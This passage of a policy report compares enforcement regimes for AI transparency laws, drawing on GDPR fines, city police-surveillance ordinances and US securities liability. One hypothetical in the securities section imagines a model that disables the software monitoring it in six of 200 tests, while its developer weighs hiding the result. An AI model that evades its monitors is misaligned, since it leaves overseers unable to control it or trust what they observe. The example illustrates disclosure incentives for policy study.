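The DPC said that it regarded none of the fines as uncollectable and that many depended on the WhatsApp case, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). We therefore can't infer that a company has only a 0.5% chance of ever paying. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld a €530 million fine on TikTok for sending European users' data to China, but told the DPC to reconsider its order suspending the transfers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator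 to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). Companies may still pay most of the money, but by then the managers who made the original decisions may have left.

The Italian court handled the problem of delay better. It agreed to suspend OpenAI's fine during the appeal only if the company provided a guarantee for the full €15 million within 60 days, which OpenAI did. A company that has provided such a guarantee can still win its appeal, but it gains much less by prolonging a case it expects to lose.

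### One regulator for most of the industry

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across Europe answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main European base. This lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, the other regulators concerned may object, and the EDPB settles any dispute. The arrangement spares companies from thirty parallel investigations. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple all have their European headquarters in Ireland, a country of about 5.4 million people, so its regulator leads most of the biggest cases.

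Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its large inquiries can take more than six years. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million, partly for failing to be transparent about location data. The conduct took place between May 2018 and February 2020 (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*). Google challenged the fine in November (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). That month the DPC also announced an €11 million fine on Tinder's owner after an inquiry it had opened in January 2020 (Data Protection Commission, 2026), and the company went to court within days.

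Critics blame a lack of will as well as a lack of staff. The campaign report *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) found that the EDPB had overruled 75% of the DPC's decisions in EU-level cases because other regulators wanted tougher action. The EDPB settles such disputes through binding decisions, but it adopted none in 2024 or 2025. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, the EDPB sees this as a sign of growing consensus. That may be right, but the absence of disputes doesn't show whether the DPC became stricter or the other regulators became less demanding.

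A new EU regulation on GDPR procedure, which applies from April 2027, sets deadlines for cross-border cases. The lead authority will have 15 months to submit a draft decision, plus up to 12 more if the case is complex. It must also send the other regulators an early summary of the main issues, so they can argue about the investigation's scope before it ends.

These deadlines would have made a great difference to the Google and Tinder inquiries, which each took more than six years. They would have changed little for WhatsApp, because the DPC sent its draft decision to other regulators after 24 months, within the new 27-month limit for complex cases. Most of the delay since then has been in the courts, where the regulation's deadlines do not apply.

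### A company with no European assets

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search tool for identifying people. The regulators of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, partly for failing to inform people or respect their rights over their data. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored an order to stop, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total about €96 million. Clearview has no office in the EU, so it has no lead authority there and each country could act alone.

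There is no sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company called the Dutch decision unenforceable and said it had no place of business or customers in the EU. European regulators cannot seize assets in the United States themselves, and American courts have traditionally declined to enforce other countries' fines. The Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Liability might at least affect where they can travel.

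The law firm CMS believes that GDPR enforcement against companies outside the EU is working. This is plausible for companies such as TikTok, which has an Irish subsidiary and millions of European users to lose. Clearview has neither, so a fine based on its worldwide turnover has little practical effect.

### Whether companies disclosed more

Supporters of large fines argue that the threat of them made boards take privacy seriously and pay for compliance. Companies did spend money on it. Before the GDPR took effect, an industry estimate put the likely compliance spending of the world's 500 largest companies at $7.8 billion.

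The timing offers some support for this argument. Martin Degeling and colleagues tracked about 6,600 popular websites in the EU through 2018. By the day the GDPR took effect, 84.5% had a privacy policy, and in some countries up to 15.7% of sites had just added one. Of the sites that already had a policy, 72.6% updated it around that date. No regulator had yet fined anyone under the new law, so these companies were responding to the duty or to the prospect of fines. But the study had no comparison group, and the improvement slowed noticeably after the law took effect.

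Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found a similar pattern in websites' use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms. Across more than 27,000 sites, the number of suppliers per site fell by 15% for visitors from the EU in the week after the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018 the overall drop had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Companies may have feared fines at first and relaxed when none arrived, or some may have switched suppliers off only until they had sorted out their consent forms.

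There is less evidence on fines that regulators actually imposed. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a fine on their own company would influence decision-makers towards more compliance, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. If that is accurate, a fine affects other companies nearly as much as the one that pays it, much like the pollution fines on American paper mills. But these are predictions from people whose budgets probably grow when managers worry about fines. About 74% of the respondents also thought that an inspector would find relevant violations at an average company, so companies' spending on compliance had apparently not made them fully compliant.

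Adrian Ford and colleagues looked at share prices after 25 GDPR fines on listed companies. The shares fell by about 1% more than expected in the three days after the announcement. For a company worth €100 billion, that is a loss of €1 billion, which is larger than nearly every GDPR fine so far. The sample is small, and investors may have been reacting to what they learned about the company rather than to the fine.

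Meta's repeated fines are poor evidence that fines do not work. Meta and WhatsApp account for nine entries on the DPC's list, worth about €2.85 billion. But every inquiry for which the list gives a number dates from April 2021 or earlier, before the DPC issued its first fine against either company in August 2021. The later fines therefore do not show that Meta kept breaking the rules after the first one.

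The clearest example of a fine that changed a large company's behaviour comes from the EU's separate rules on electronic communications. In January 2022 France's regulator announced a €150 million fine on Google for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. It gave Google three months to fix this, after which the company would owe a further €100,000 for each day of delay. Google began introducing a "reject all" button in April. These rules have no one-stop shop, so the French regulator could act without waiting for Ireland's. One case is not enough to tell whether the fine, the daily penalty or the deadline mattered most, but Google faced all three within months rather than years.

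Companies also report many data breaches, despite the lower maximum and the small fine on Twitter. DLA Piper counted an average of 443 notifications a day in the year to January 2026, up 22%. Nobody knows how many breaches go unreported, and the increase may just reflect more cyberattacks. Regulators now have more reports than they can usefully read, and the European Commission has proposed limiting the duty to report to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. An AI regulator that supervises a few large developers can set a much lower threshold for reports.

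### What carries over to the AI Act

The AI Act does not apply the GDPR's one-stop shop to developers of general-purpose models. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can fine them under the Act, so a developer cannot escape an unfinished case by opening a subsidiary in Dublin. The office should also have fewer cases to handle at once, because it oversees so few developers.

Collecting the money should be easier too. Developers would appeal to the EU courts, where an appeal does not automatically suspend payment. In competition cases, the Commission makes companies that appeal either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Appeals can still be very slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and a court annulled that fine in 2022.

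One risk of having a single enforcer is that no other European regulator can overrule the Commission if it is too lenient with an AI developer, perhaps because it fears a trade dispute with the United States. Under the GDPR, by contrast, other regulators could force the DPC to raise the low fine it had proposed for WhatsApp.

Developers are also unlikely to pay close to the maximum. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the AI Act's maximum is $600 million. If the Commission imposed the same fraction of the maximum as the DPC did on WhatsApp, the fine would be about $46 million. At the fraction used against Twitter for its late report, it would be about $5 million, less than a third of the $17 million a company could gain by hiding an incident to avoid a month's delay to a profitable product. To deter concealment, the Commission would have to penalize a hidden incident far more severely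 than the DPC penalized a late report, and it has not yet shown that it will.

Companies could also dispute whose turnover the percentage applies to. The Act refers to the provider's turnover, so a group that develops its models in a subsidiary might argue, as in the ILVA case, that only the subsidiary's revenue counts. A developer with no assets in Europe could ignore a fine, as Clearview has. The Commission could then restrict its model's access to the European market, which would hurt a company that sells subscriptions there but have little effect on a model that anyone can download.

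## Who may enforce the duty under police surveillance ordinances

Under both SB 53 and the AI Act, a developer is not fined if a single authority chooses not to act. Some American cities have tried other arrangements in ordinances (local laws), passed since 2013, that make their police disclose surveillance technology such as drones, licence plate readers and "stingrays", devices that imitate phone masts to track mobile phones. The duties are similar across cities, but who can enforce them varies a great deal.

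### How a city approves a technology

Many of the ordinances draw on a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. Fidler (2020), in *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment*, compared the fourteen that local governments had passed by August 2020 and described Oakland's procedure as a gold standard:

1. The police write an impact report, which explains what the technology does and how it could affect residents, and a use policy, which sets rules for using it.
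2. A separate Privacy Advisory Commission reviews both documents and makes a recommendation.
3. The city council votes at a public hearing.
4. Each year the police report on how they used the technology, and the commission can ask for more information or recommend changes.

Where police need the council's approval before using a surveillance tool, the council can withhold it until the paperwork is done, without proving a breach to a judge. New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police department to publish use policies and report on its tools, but not to get approval for them, so the city's council lacks that power. Of the surveillance ordinances, the POST Act is the most like SB 53, which similarly lets developers release a model without permission.

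### Who can act on a breach

The table combines Fidler's comparison with the evidence rules that DeGroff and Fox Cahn (2021) listed in *New CCOPS on the Beat*. Several places appear more than once because they have more than one kind of clause.

| Clause | Who has to act | Places |
|---|---|---|
| No right to sue | The council or mayor | Nashville, Yellow Springs, Madison, New York; Palo Alto expressly bans suits |
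| Right to sue after notice and time to cure | A resident | Santa Clara County, Berkeley, Davis, San Francisco, Seattle |
| Broad right to sue | A resident | Oakland, Cambridge, Lawrence, Somerville |
| Workplace discipline | The employer | Oakland, Lawrence, Yellow Springs |
| Criminal penalty for intentional breaches | A prosecutor | Santa Clara County, Davis |
| Exclusion of evidence | A criminal defendant | Boston, Somerville, Springfield (facial recognition bans only) |

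The right to sue was usually the most disputed part of an ordinance. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, it was in the first draft but not the next. It was later restored with a requirement that residents give notice and wait 90 days before suing, but the council finally passed it without that requirement. A resident who wins under the Cambridge clause gets a court order enforcing the ordinance. This matters more than damages here because few people could put a dollar value on the harm from a missing report.

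Criminal penalties met even more resistance. Santa Clara County kept its criminal penalty clause despite repeated objections from the county's lawyer, while San Francisco removed one from its ordinance at the final reading.

Excluding evidence lets criminal defendants enforce the rule. They have lawyers and a strong motive, because they may escape conviction if they show that the police broke it. But exclusion works only if the surveillance leads to a prosecution and the defence finds out about the surveillance. It doesn't penalise police for failing to write an annual report, and the Massachusetts cities use it only to enforce their bans on facial recognition.

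### Cities where nobody could sue

Seattle passed the first of these ordinances in 2013 with no enforcement clause. In 2016 it emerged that the city's police had bought Geofeedia, a program for monitoring social media, without telling anyone the ordinance required them to inform. The council responded in 2017 by adding a limited right to sue, annual reviews and more public consultation.

Detroit's 2021 ordinance doesn't specify what happens if the city breaks it. The council must publish an annual surveillance report by 30 April, but in late 2023 the news site BridgeDetroit could find none online. Officials said the council's report was available only through a freedom of information request. The latest annual report from the police was from 2019, before the ordinance existed.

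Detroit's council could have refused to pay for new equipment until the reports appeared, but it rarely used that power. In late 2023 it approved a $64,650 contract for fingerprint scanners without an impact report. Gabriela Santiago-Romero, who chairs the committee that examines such contracts, cast the only vote against the contract and later said she should have delayed it. The police had used similar scanners since 2018, so the ordinance probably didn't require a report, but the council could still have asked for one.

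New York's police published their policies, and the city's inspector general for the police reported in 2022 that the department had largely met the letter of the POST Act. The report also found that the policies relied on generic language and often covered several technologies at once. The inspector general can criticise such policies but can't make the department rewrite them. DeGroff and Fox Cahn had warned in 2021 that boilerplate reports could hide details that residents need.

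### San Francisco's missing policies

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance includes a right to sue and requires the city to audit its own compliance. The Board of Supervisors, the city's council, wrote into it that "legally enforceable safeguards" must be in place before any surveillance technology is deployed. Departments had until 27 December 2019 to propose policies for the technology they already used.

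In October 2025 the San Francisco Controller's Office published its audit, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*. The city had approved 53 use policies by August 2024, but 31 technologies that predated the ordinance still had none. The police owned 22 of those, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots.

The auditors found that no single body in San Francisco was responsible for checking compliance. A technology committee helped departments write their policies, but it had no extra money for the work and assigned one full-time employee to it. San Jose, a nearby city with a similar review process, had four full-time privacy staff and one part-time. Those staff checked the logs showing who had used the police's licence plate readers. In San Francisco, the public often had to rely on what departments said about themselves.

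Departments submitted all 12 annual reports in the auditors' sample on time, but some gave little detail. The Fire Department wrote only that its drone "technology has been used according to policy". San Francisco's police reported how many alerts their gunshot sensors had produced, whereas San Jose reported that 64% of its alerts were real gunshots and 19% were false alarms. San Jose's figures help a council decide whether the sensors are worth the money.

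In an emergency, the police can also use a technology without a policy if they send the Board a report within 60 days. They filed four of six such reports on time, one eight days late and one 45 days late. The auditors could count only the reports that departments had posted online, so they couldn't tell whether other emergency uses had gone unreported.

### Two lawsuits against San Francisco

The first major lawsuit under San Francisco's ordinance arose from the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. The city's police had obtained access to a private network of cameras run by a business association in Union Square. Activists who took part in the protests sued, with support from the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They asked a court to order the city to enforce its ordinance, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Williams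 v. City and County of San Francisco (Illegal Surveillance)*.

The city won because of a grace period that lets departments keep using technology they had before the ordinance until the Board approves or rejects a policy for it. In its appeal brief, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) pointed out that the police had used the same camera network for the 2019 Pride parade, shortly before the ordinance took effect. The trial court ruled for the city in March 2022, and the activists lost again on appeal in *Williams v. City of San Francisco* (2023). By then the Board had already approved a policy on private cameras.

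The grace period gave departments an incentive to ignore the deadline for submitting a policy. A department that submitted one on time risked a rejection, which would end its right to use the technology, while a department that missed the deadline could keep using it indefinitely. A right to sue adds little here, because a judge can only enforce the ordinance as written. Detroit residents lost a case over gunshot sensors for much the same reason, when the city successfully argued that equipment already in use was exempt from reporting.

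In June 2023, Secure Justice, a non-profit run by Brian Hofer, who wrote San Francisco's ordinance, sent the police a letter alleging that they had missed the deadline for submitting their policies. The ordinance gives the city 30 days to correct a violation after such a letter. The police could have submitted drafts in that time but could not have had them approved, because a proposed policy must be online for at least 30 days before the Board considers it.

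Secure Justice sued in July 2024, alleging that the police had used unapproved technology, left information out of their paperwork and broken the city's ban on facial recognition. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported that the case was ongoing in autumn 2025. More than two years after the letter, the 22 police technologies still had no approved policies, according to the audit.

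Meanwhile the city loosened the rules. In March 2024 voters exempted police body cameras and public safety cameras, and let the police try out other technologies for a year before proposing a policy. That December the Board changed the annual reports to one every two years. In July 2026 it voted 7–4 for a 362-page cleanup of the city's code that cut the surveillance audit from every year to every five years, Mission Local (2026) reported. Residents who want to sue will therefore have less information.

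The Board's weaker oversight has left more of that work to other bodies. In September 2026 the mayor tightened the rules for the city's licence plate cameras after its Human Rights Commission found gaps in oversight, but he did not adopt all of the commission's recommendations (Maxwell 2026, *SF Adds New Flock Safeguards Following Human Rights Commission Investigation*).

Private suits have had more success elsewhere in California. A 2015 state law requires local governments to approve stingrays at a public meeting and lets residents sue if they don't. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, used that right for the first time in 2020, against the city of Vallejo. A county judge sided with the group later that year, ruling that the council could not leave the policy to the police. The duty was simple to test in court because it depended on whether the council had adopted a policy in public.

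### San Diego's deadline

San Diego's 2022 ordinance set a much tougher rule for existing technology. Departments had a year to get approval, and then had to stop using anything the council had not approved. Because permission would expire automatically, a department could not gain by delaying, and nobody had to sue.

The city turned out to have hundreds of technologies to review, far more than it could get through in a year. In 2023, before the deadline, the council extended it by three years, to 2026. In early 2024, the council narrowed the ordinance so that fewer technologies needed review.

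The council's decision to extend the deadline is understandable. The deadline covered every unapproved technology at once, so enforcing it would have meant switching off useful and harmless systems along with intrusive ones, and residents would have borne much of the burden. But because the council could rewrite its own rule, departments had good reason to doubt that the deadline was final. The second deadline is a fairer test, since departments had four years to prepare for it.

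Staggered deadlines would have made the original threat more believable. San Francisco's auditors complained that their city used the same process for a device that anonymously counts park visitors as for a drone capable of facial recognition. If San Diego had required approval for its ten most intrusive technologies in the first year and left the rest for later, the council could have enforced the deadline without disrupting much else.

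### Oakland's commission

Oakland combines a broad right to sue with a commission that reviews police submissions. In 2019 the commission rejected a report on cooperation with federal agencies because it wasn't transparent enough. In February 2020 it asked for changes to a report on emergency drone use because the report appeared to reveal breaches of the ordinance. After debates at three commission meetings, the council approved a drone policy that December but barred the police from buying drones with city money.

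Oakland's police also filed a report on their stingrays every year from 2017 to 2019. They used the devices three times in 2017, always in homicide investigations. Fidler contrasts this with Baltimore, where similar records came out only after lengthy freedom of information battles. Those records filled more than 30 pages for 2014, and only about 14% of the uses related to homicides. The ordinance explains why Oakland's residents could learn the number without such battles. It may not explain the gap in use, because the cities differ in many other ways.

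Berkeley's mayor and several councillors achieved something similar without a lawsuit. When the city manager tried to bypass the normal process for acquiring a system to photograph streets, they forced the purchase back through that process.

Even Oakland's system has a large gap, because its commission can question a vague report but cannot easily notice what a report leaves out. In July 2025 it emerged that police in both Oakland and San Francisco had shared licence plate data with federal agencies, apparently in breach of state law. Wrong software settings may have been to blame, in which case the police themselves may not have known about the sharing.

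### Do stronger clauses lead to better compliance?

Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, also recorded how far each place had put its ordinance into practice. Sorting those results by whether residents could sue gives this picture:

| Record by September 2020 | Residents can sue | Residents cannot sue |
|---|---|---|
| Most complete | Santa Clara County, Oakland, Davis | None |
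| Partial | Seattle, Cambridge, Berkeley, San Francisco | None |
| Inactive | Somerville, Lawrence | Yellow Springs, Palo Alto |
| Unclear or too new | None | Nashville, Madison, New York |

All seven active places let residents sue, but only two places without that right had a record to judge. If the right made no difference, both would still fall among the four inactive places about 11% of the time by chance. Somerville is also hard to classify, because a mayor's order with no right to sue came before its ordinance. Counting it as a place without the right cuts the figure to about 2%, which shows that the sample is too small to be strong evidence.

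Penalties for individual employees show a similar pattern. The three places with the most complete records all combined a right to sue with either criminal penalties or workplace discipline. But Lawrence also had a right to sue and workplace discipline, and its ordinance was inactive.

These patterns have other possible explanations. The inactive places tend to be smaller, and Fidler suggests they may have bought little surveillance technology. Yellow Springs, with about 3,700 residents, may have had nothing to report. Cities also chose their own clauses, and a city with determined privacy campaigners is more likely to pass a strong ordinance. The same campaigners will then attend the meetings and read the reports, so Oakland might have complied just as well without a right to sue.

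An active ordinance can also be badly enforced. San Francisco's counted as active in 2020, and the auditors later found its 31 missing policies. Seattle added a right to sue after its first ordinance failed, and by 2019 it had at least 29 technologies under review. But it changed several other rules at the same time, and critics complained that the new reviews took six months or more. The evidence is consistent with the idea that a right to sue helps, but it can't show how much.

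### The case against private suits

In September 2025, San Francisco supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed ending courts' power to make the city pay the legal fees of people who win cases under the ordinance. He called the ordinance "absurdly detailed and onerous" and said that suits over "bogus" violations had wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also accused Hofer of a "legislate-and-litigate" scheme in which campaigners write a complicated law and then earn fees by suing over it.

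EFF replied that most residents cannot enforce the law without a lawyer, and that officials who oversee other officials often lack the resources or don't want to report their colleagues. It gave the example of a state law that requires police to get approval before acquiring military equipment but has no enforcement mechanism. EFF said San Francisco's police knowingly ignored that law. EFF has an interest in the outcome because it supported the lawsuit over the Union Square cameras.

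Fee awards do not explain baseless suits well, because only winners receive them. The activists in the Union Square case lost, so their lawyers earned nothing from the fee clause. The city still had to pay for its own defence, but Dorsey's bill would not have changed that. A rule that makes plaintiffs pay when a judge finds their case frivolous would address his complaint more directly, without discouraging people with good cases.

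His point about complexity is stronger. The auditors found that most of the departments they checked had skipped some steps for approving a policy, but that this did little harm because the steps largely duplicated the Board's normal procedure. A plaintiff could still have sued over the skipped steps. Legislators can reduce that risk by removing pointless steps, as the Board did in December 2024, and by limiting suits to breaches that keep information from the public, which would exclude errors such as sending a form to the wrong office. The local news site 48 Hills, in *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), called the ordinance a success because supervisors and the public could see each year what the police were using, a benefit that suits over missing reports protect.

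The threat of a suit could also lead police lawyers to prefer vague reports, because a detailed one might help a plaintiff. But New York's police wrote generic policies even though their ordinance includes no right to sue. A department that wants to avoid criticism already has reason enough to be vague. A law can address this by specifying what a report must contain, such as the share of a sensor's alerts that were false.

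### Police departments and AI developers

A city council approves its police department's budget and, in most of these cities, each new surveillance technology, so it can often enforce the duty without going to court. California has neither power over an AI developer, so private suits would matter more for enforcing AI transparency duties than they do in a city with an active council.

Cities need private lawsuits partly because councils and police belong to the same government. Detroit's council may not have wanted a public quarrel with its own police department. An Attorney General has less reason to protect a private company, and Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that at least one was willing to confront a large developer. Political pressure could still make a future Attorney General more reluctant to do so, particularly in a state that depends heavily on the industry's taxes.

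When a city pays a plaintiff's legal fees, taxpayers cover them and the officials responsible may not notice. An AI developer would pay from its own funds, but legal fees alone would hardly deter a large company. A court order to publish the document would matter more, because a company that disobeyed it could face escalating fines for contempt.

Residents would also know less about a developer than about their police, because they can see cameras in the street and request public records but cannot request a company's internal files. Their suits would therefore work best for documents that the law already requires developers to publish. If a framework or model report were missing, a resident could send the company a letter, wait 30 days and then ask a judge to order publication. Unlike San Francisco's police, the company would not need a council's approval to correct the breach, so 30 days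 should be plenty.

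## Liability for false and incomplete statements in securities law

A judge can order a company to publish a missing report, but the company may then publish one that is false or leaves out the worst results. US securities law has dealt with this problem since the 1930s. Companies that sell shares to the public must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Both the SEC and investors can sue over what those reports contain.

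Most large AI developers are now subject to these rules. Google's parent company and Meta have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold $75 billion of shares in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Parekh (2026) expects OpenAI to go public in 2027.

### Who can act, and what they must prove

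| Rule | Who enforces it | What they must prove | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC reporting rules | SEC | A required report is missing, late or wrong | Civil penalties and court orders |
| Rule 10b-5 | SEC; investors who bought or sold shares | An important statement was false or misleading, and the company knew this or was reckless; investors must also prove that it caused their loss | Penalties; damages |
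| Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 | Investors who bought shares from the offering | The offering document contained an important falsehood or omission | Damages, up to the offer price |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | SEC; federal prosecutors | An executive certified a false report; for a crime, the executive must have known | Civil penalties; up to $5 million and 20 years in prison |

The SEC doesn't need to show bad intent to penalise a late report. In September 2024 it settled with 23 firms and individuals that had reported their shareholdings or trades late. The penalties ran from $10,000 for some individuals to $750,000 for one firm. Failing to file a model report is a similar breach, since officials can find both by comparing dates.

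For the gravest violations, a court can make a company pay about $1.2 million per violation or its gain from the violation, whichever is larger. SB 53 has a similar fixed amount but no alternative based on the gain. Such an alternative helps only somewhat. If a company gains $17 million by hiding an incident and the maximum penalty is also $17 million, the company can expect to profit unless it is certain to be caught. The SEC can also make the company give up its profit, which brings the total to $34 million, but even that deters only if the chance of paying is above 50%.

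Rule 10b-5 is the general ban on fraud in buying and selling securities. Investors usually sue as a group, and they must show that the company made a misleading statement knowingly or recklessly. Many cases fail on that point, because investors who have not yet seen any internal documents need strong evidence of what managers knew. Cases that survive can lead to large settlements. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, put the median settlement in 2024 at $14 million, fourteen times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

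Section 11 is much stricter. It applies to the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The company is liable for an important error, even an honest one, although it can reduce the damages by showing that the shares fell for another reason. Directors, the executives who sign and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated properly. The banks therefore have their own reason to question what the company tells them.

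### Executives who sign for the report

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives said they had not known about the frauds. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that they have checked the company's procedures for getting information to them. The last statement makes ignorance a weaker excuse, because an executive who never set up such procedures has signed a false statement.

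Section 906 requires a separate certificate that the report fairly presents the company's finances. An executive who knowingly signs a false one faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the executive does so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under it, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to the fraud. Evidence that investors learn much from a signature is also hard to find. In 2002 the SEC ordered 947 large companies to have their executives swear to their accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no unusual share-price reaction, whether a company certified on time or not. Investors may already have known which accounts to distrust. The study also could not measure whether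 the rule achieved its main purpose, which is to make executives check their accounts more carefully before they sign.

SB 53 doesn't require a named executive to certify a safety framework or model report. Adding this requirement would impose little burden, and section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a better template than section 906, because an executive may not know whether a model is dangerous but can be expected to know whether the company has a system for reporting bad test results to senior management.

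### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court decided how far Rule 10b-5(b), which covers false and misleading statements, applies to silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. Macquarie did not discuss how an upcoming international rule restricting that fuel in shipping would affect its business. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%.

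Moab Partners, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their results. The Supreme Court unanimously held that breaking this duty was not enough for a suit under Rule 10b-5(b). Investors must point to a statement that the missing information made misleading.

The Supreme Court defined a "pure omission" as silence that implies nothing in its context, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions"*. A half-truth is a statement that is accurate "only so far as it goes, while omitting critical qualifying information", as quoted in Baker and Dikkers (2024), *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

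The decision left other remedies in place. The SEC can still enforce Item 303, and investors can still sue under Section 11 when a company omits facts it was required to state. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P* notes that the Court relied on the fact that Congress had created liability for pure omissions in Section 11 but not in the law behind Rule 10b-5. But Section 11 covers only the documents for a share sale. If a company leaves something out of a later annual report, investors must show that the omission turned a statement into a half-truth, or else rely on the SEC to act.

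### An invented safety report

Suppose a listed AI developer runs 200 tests to see whether its new model will switch off the software that monitors it, and the model does so in six of them. The company expects to lose $50 million in sales if it publishes this result. It could instead write that it tested the model thoroughly and that "our safeguards performed well", or it could leave the tests out. Its lawyers estimate a 20% chance that investors would successfully sue over the vague statement, at a likely cost of $400 million.

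| What the company publishes | Lost sales | Expected cost of investor suits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full result | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| "Our safeguards performed well" | $0 | $80 million | $80 million |
| Nothing about the test | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Rule 10b-5(b) deters misleading statements, but a company that considered only this rule would publish nothing rather than the full result.

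A duty to report the test changes this only if the expected penalty exceeds $50 million. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, so leaving out the test could be a violation. But even if the company were certain to pay the maximum penalty of $1 million, staying silent would cost it $49 million less than reporting the test.

A reporting duty alone would not be enough either. If silence cost the company $60 million but misleading statements carried no penalty, the company would publish the vague sentence. SB 53 sets the same maximum penalty for both kinds of breach, although a false report is harder to detect than a missing one.

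The example assumes that the company has made no other claims about the model's safety. If its website promised to publish every serious test result, leaving this one out could make that promise a half-truth. Because the law targets fraud, companies that say a lot about safety are more exposed to such suits than companies that say little, which is an odd result for the public.

### Laws that exist and laws that governments enforce

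Researchers have studied the effect of enforcement more closely in financial markets than in most other fields. In a 2002 paper, Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk examined laws against insider trading (trading on important information that the public doesn't have). Of 103 countries with stock markets, 87 had such a law, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under it.

Bhattacharya and Daouk then looked at the cost of equity, the return that investors demand for holding a country's shares. Investors should accept a lower return if they trust the market more. After controlling for several other differences, they found that the cost of equity did not change when a country passed its law but fell significantly after its first prosecution.

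A government that brings its first insider trading prosecution may also be reforming its markets in other ways, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. The finding also concerns trading rather than disclosure. Still, the laws themselves made no measurable difference, which is hard to explain unless investors doubted that anyone would enforce them.

In 2009 the same researchers reported that the cost of equity rose in some countries that passed a law and didn't enforce it. They argue that honest traders obey an unenforced law, which leaves more profit for those who break it. AI developers could face a similar problem. If one laboratory reports its dangerous findings and its rivals ignore the duty to report theirs, the honest laboratory gives away information and gets none in return.

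Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz had a better way to separate the law's effects from those of other changes. The European Union adopted two directives, one against market abuse and one on company disclosure, with deadlines in October 2004 and January 2007. Member states put them into national law at different times, mostly because their legislatures worked at different speeds. The researchers could therefore compare countries where the rules had just taken effect with countries where the same rules were not yet in force.

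Shares became easier to trade after the directives took effect, a sign that investors were less worried about trading with someone better informed. The improvement was larger in countries that implemented the directives more strictly and in those with a stronger record of regulation, so countries with weak regulation fell further behind. California, New York and Illinois may likewise get quite different results from laws that share most of their wording.

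### What companies lose besides the fine

Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin examined all 585 companies that the SEC pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Fines and legal settlements averaged $23.5 million per company. They also measured how far each company's shares fell as news of its case came out, and divided the fall into parts.

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar and an estimated $3.08 more when the truth emerged. Legal penalties accounted for $0.36 of the extra loss and damage to reputation for $2.71 (the figures are rounded). Damage to reputation here means the profits that investors expected the company to lose because customers, suppliers and lenders would trust it less.

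The estimate of reputational loss is what remained after subtracting the other parts, so it also includes any errors in those parts and the effect of any other bad news that came out at the same time. The sample includes only companies that the SEC caught. But a ratio above seven leaves a lot of room for error. It suggests that a modest fine can matter a great deal if the investigation behind it convinces customers and lenders that the company lied to them.

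### Boilerplate, forecasts and SolarWinds

Companies protect themselves with long lists of "risk factors", from lawsuits to earthquakes, which make it harder for investors to claim in court that they were not warned. These lists offer the least protection when they describe as possible something that has already happened. Google's parent company warned in 2018 that privacy problems could hurt its business, after it had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data on its Google+ network. A federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over this, and the company later settled for $350 million.

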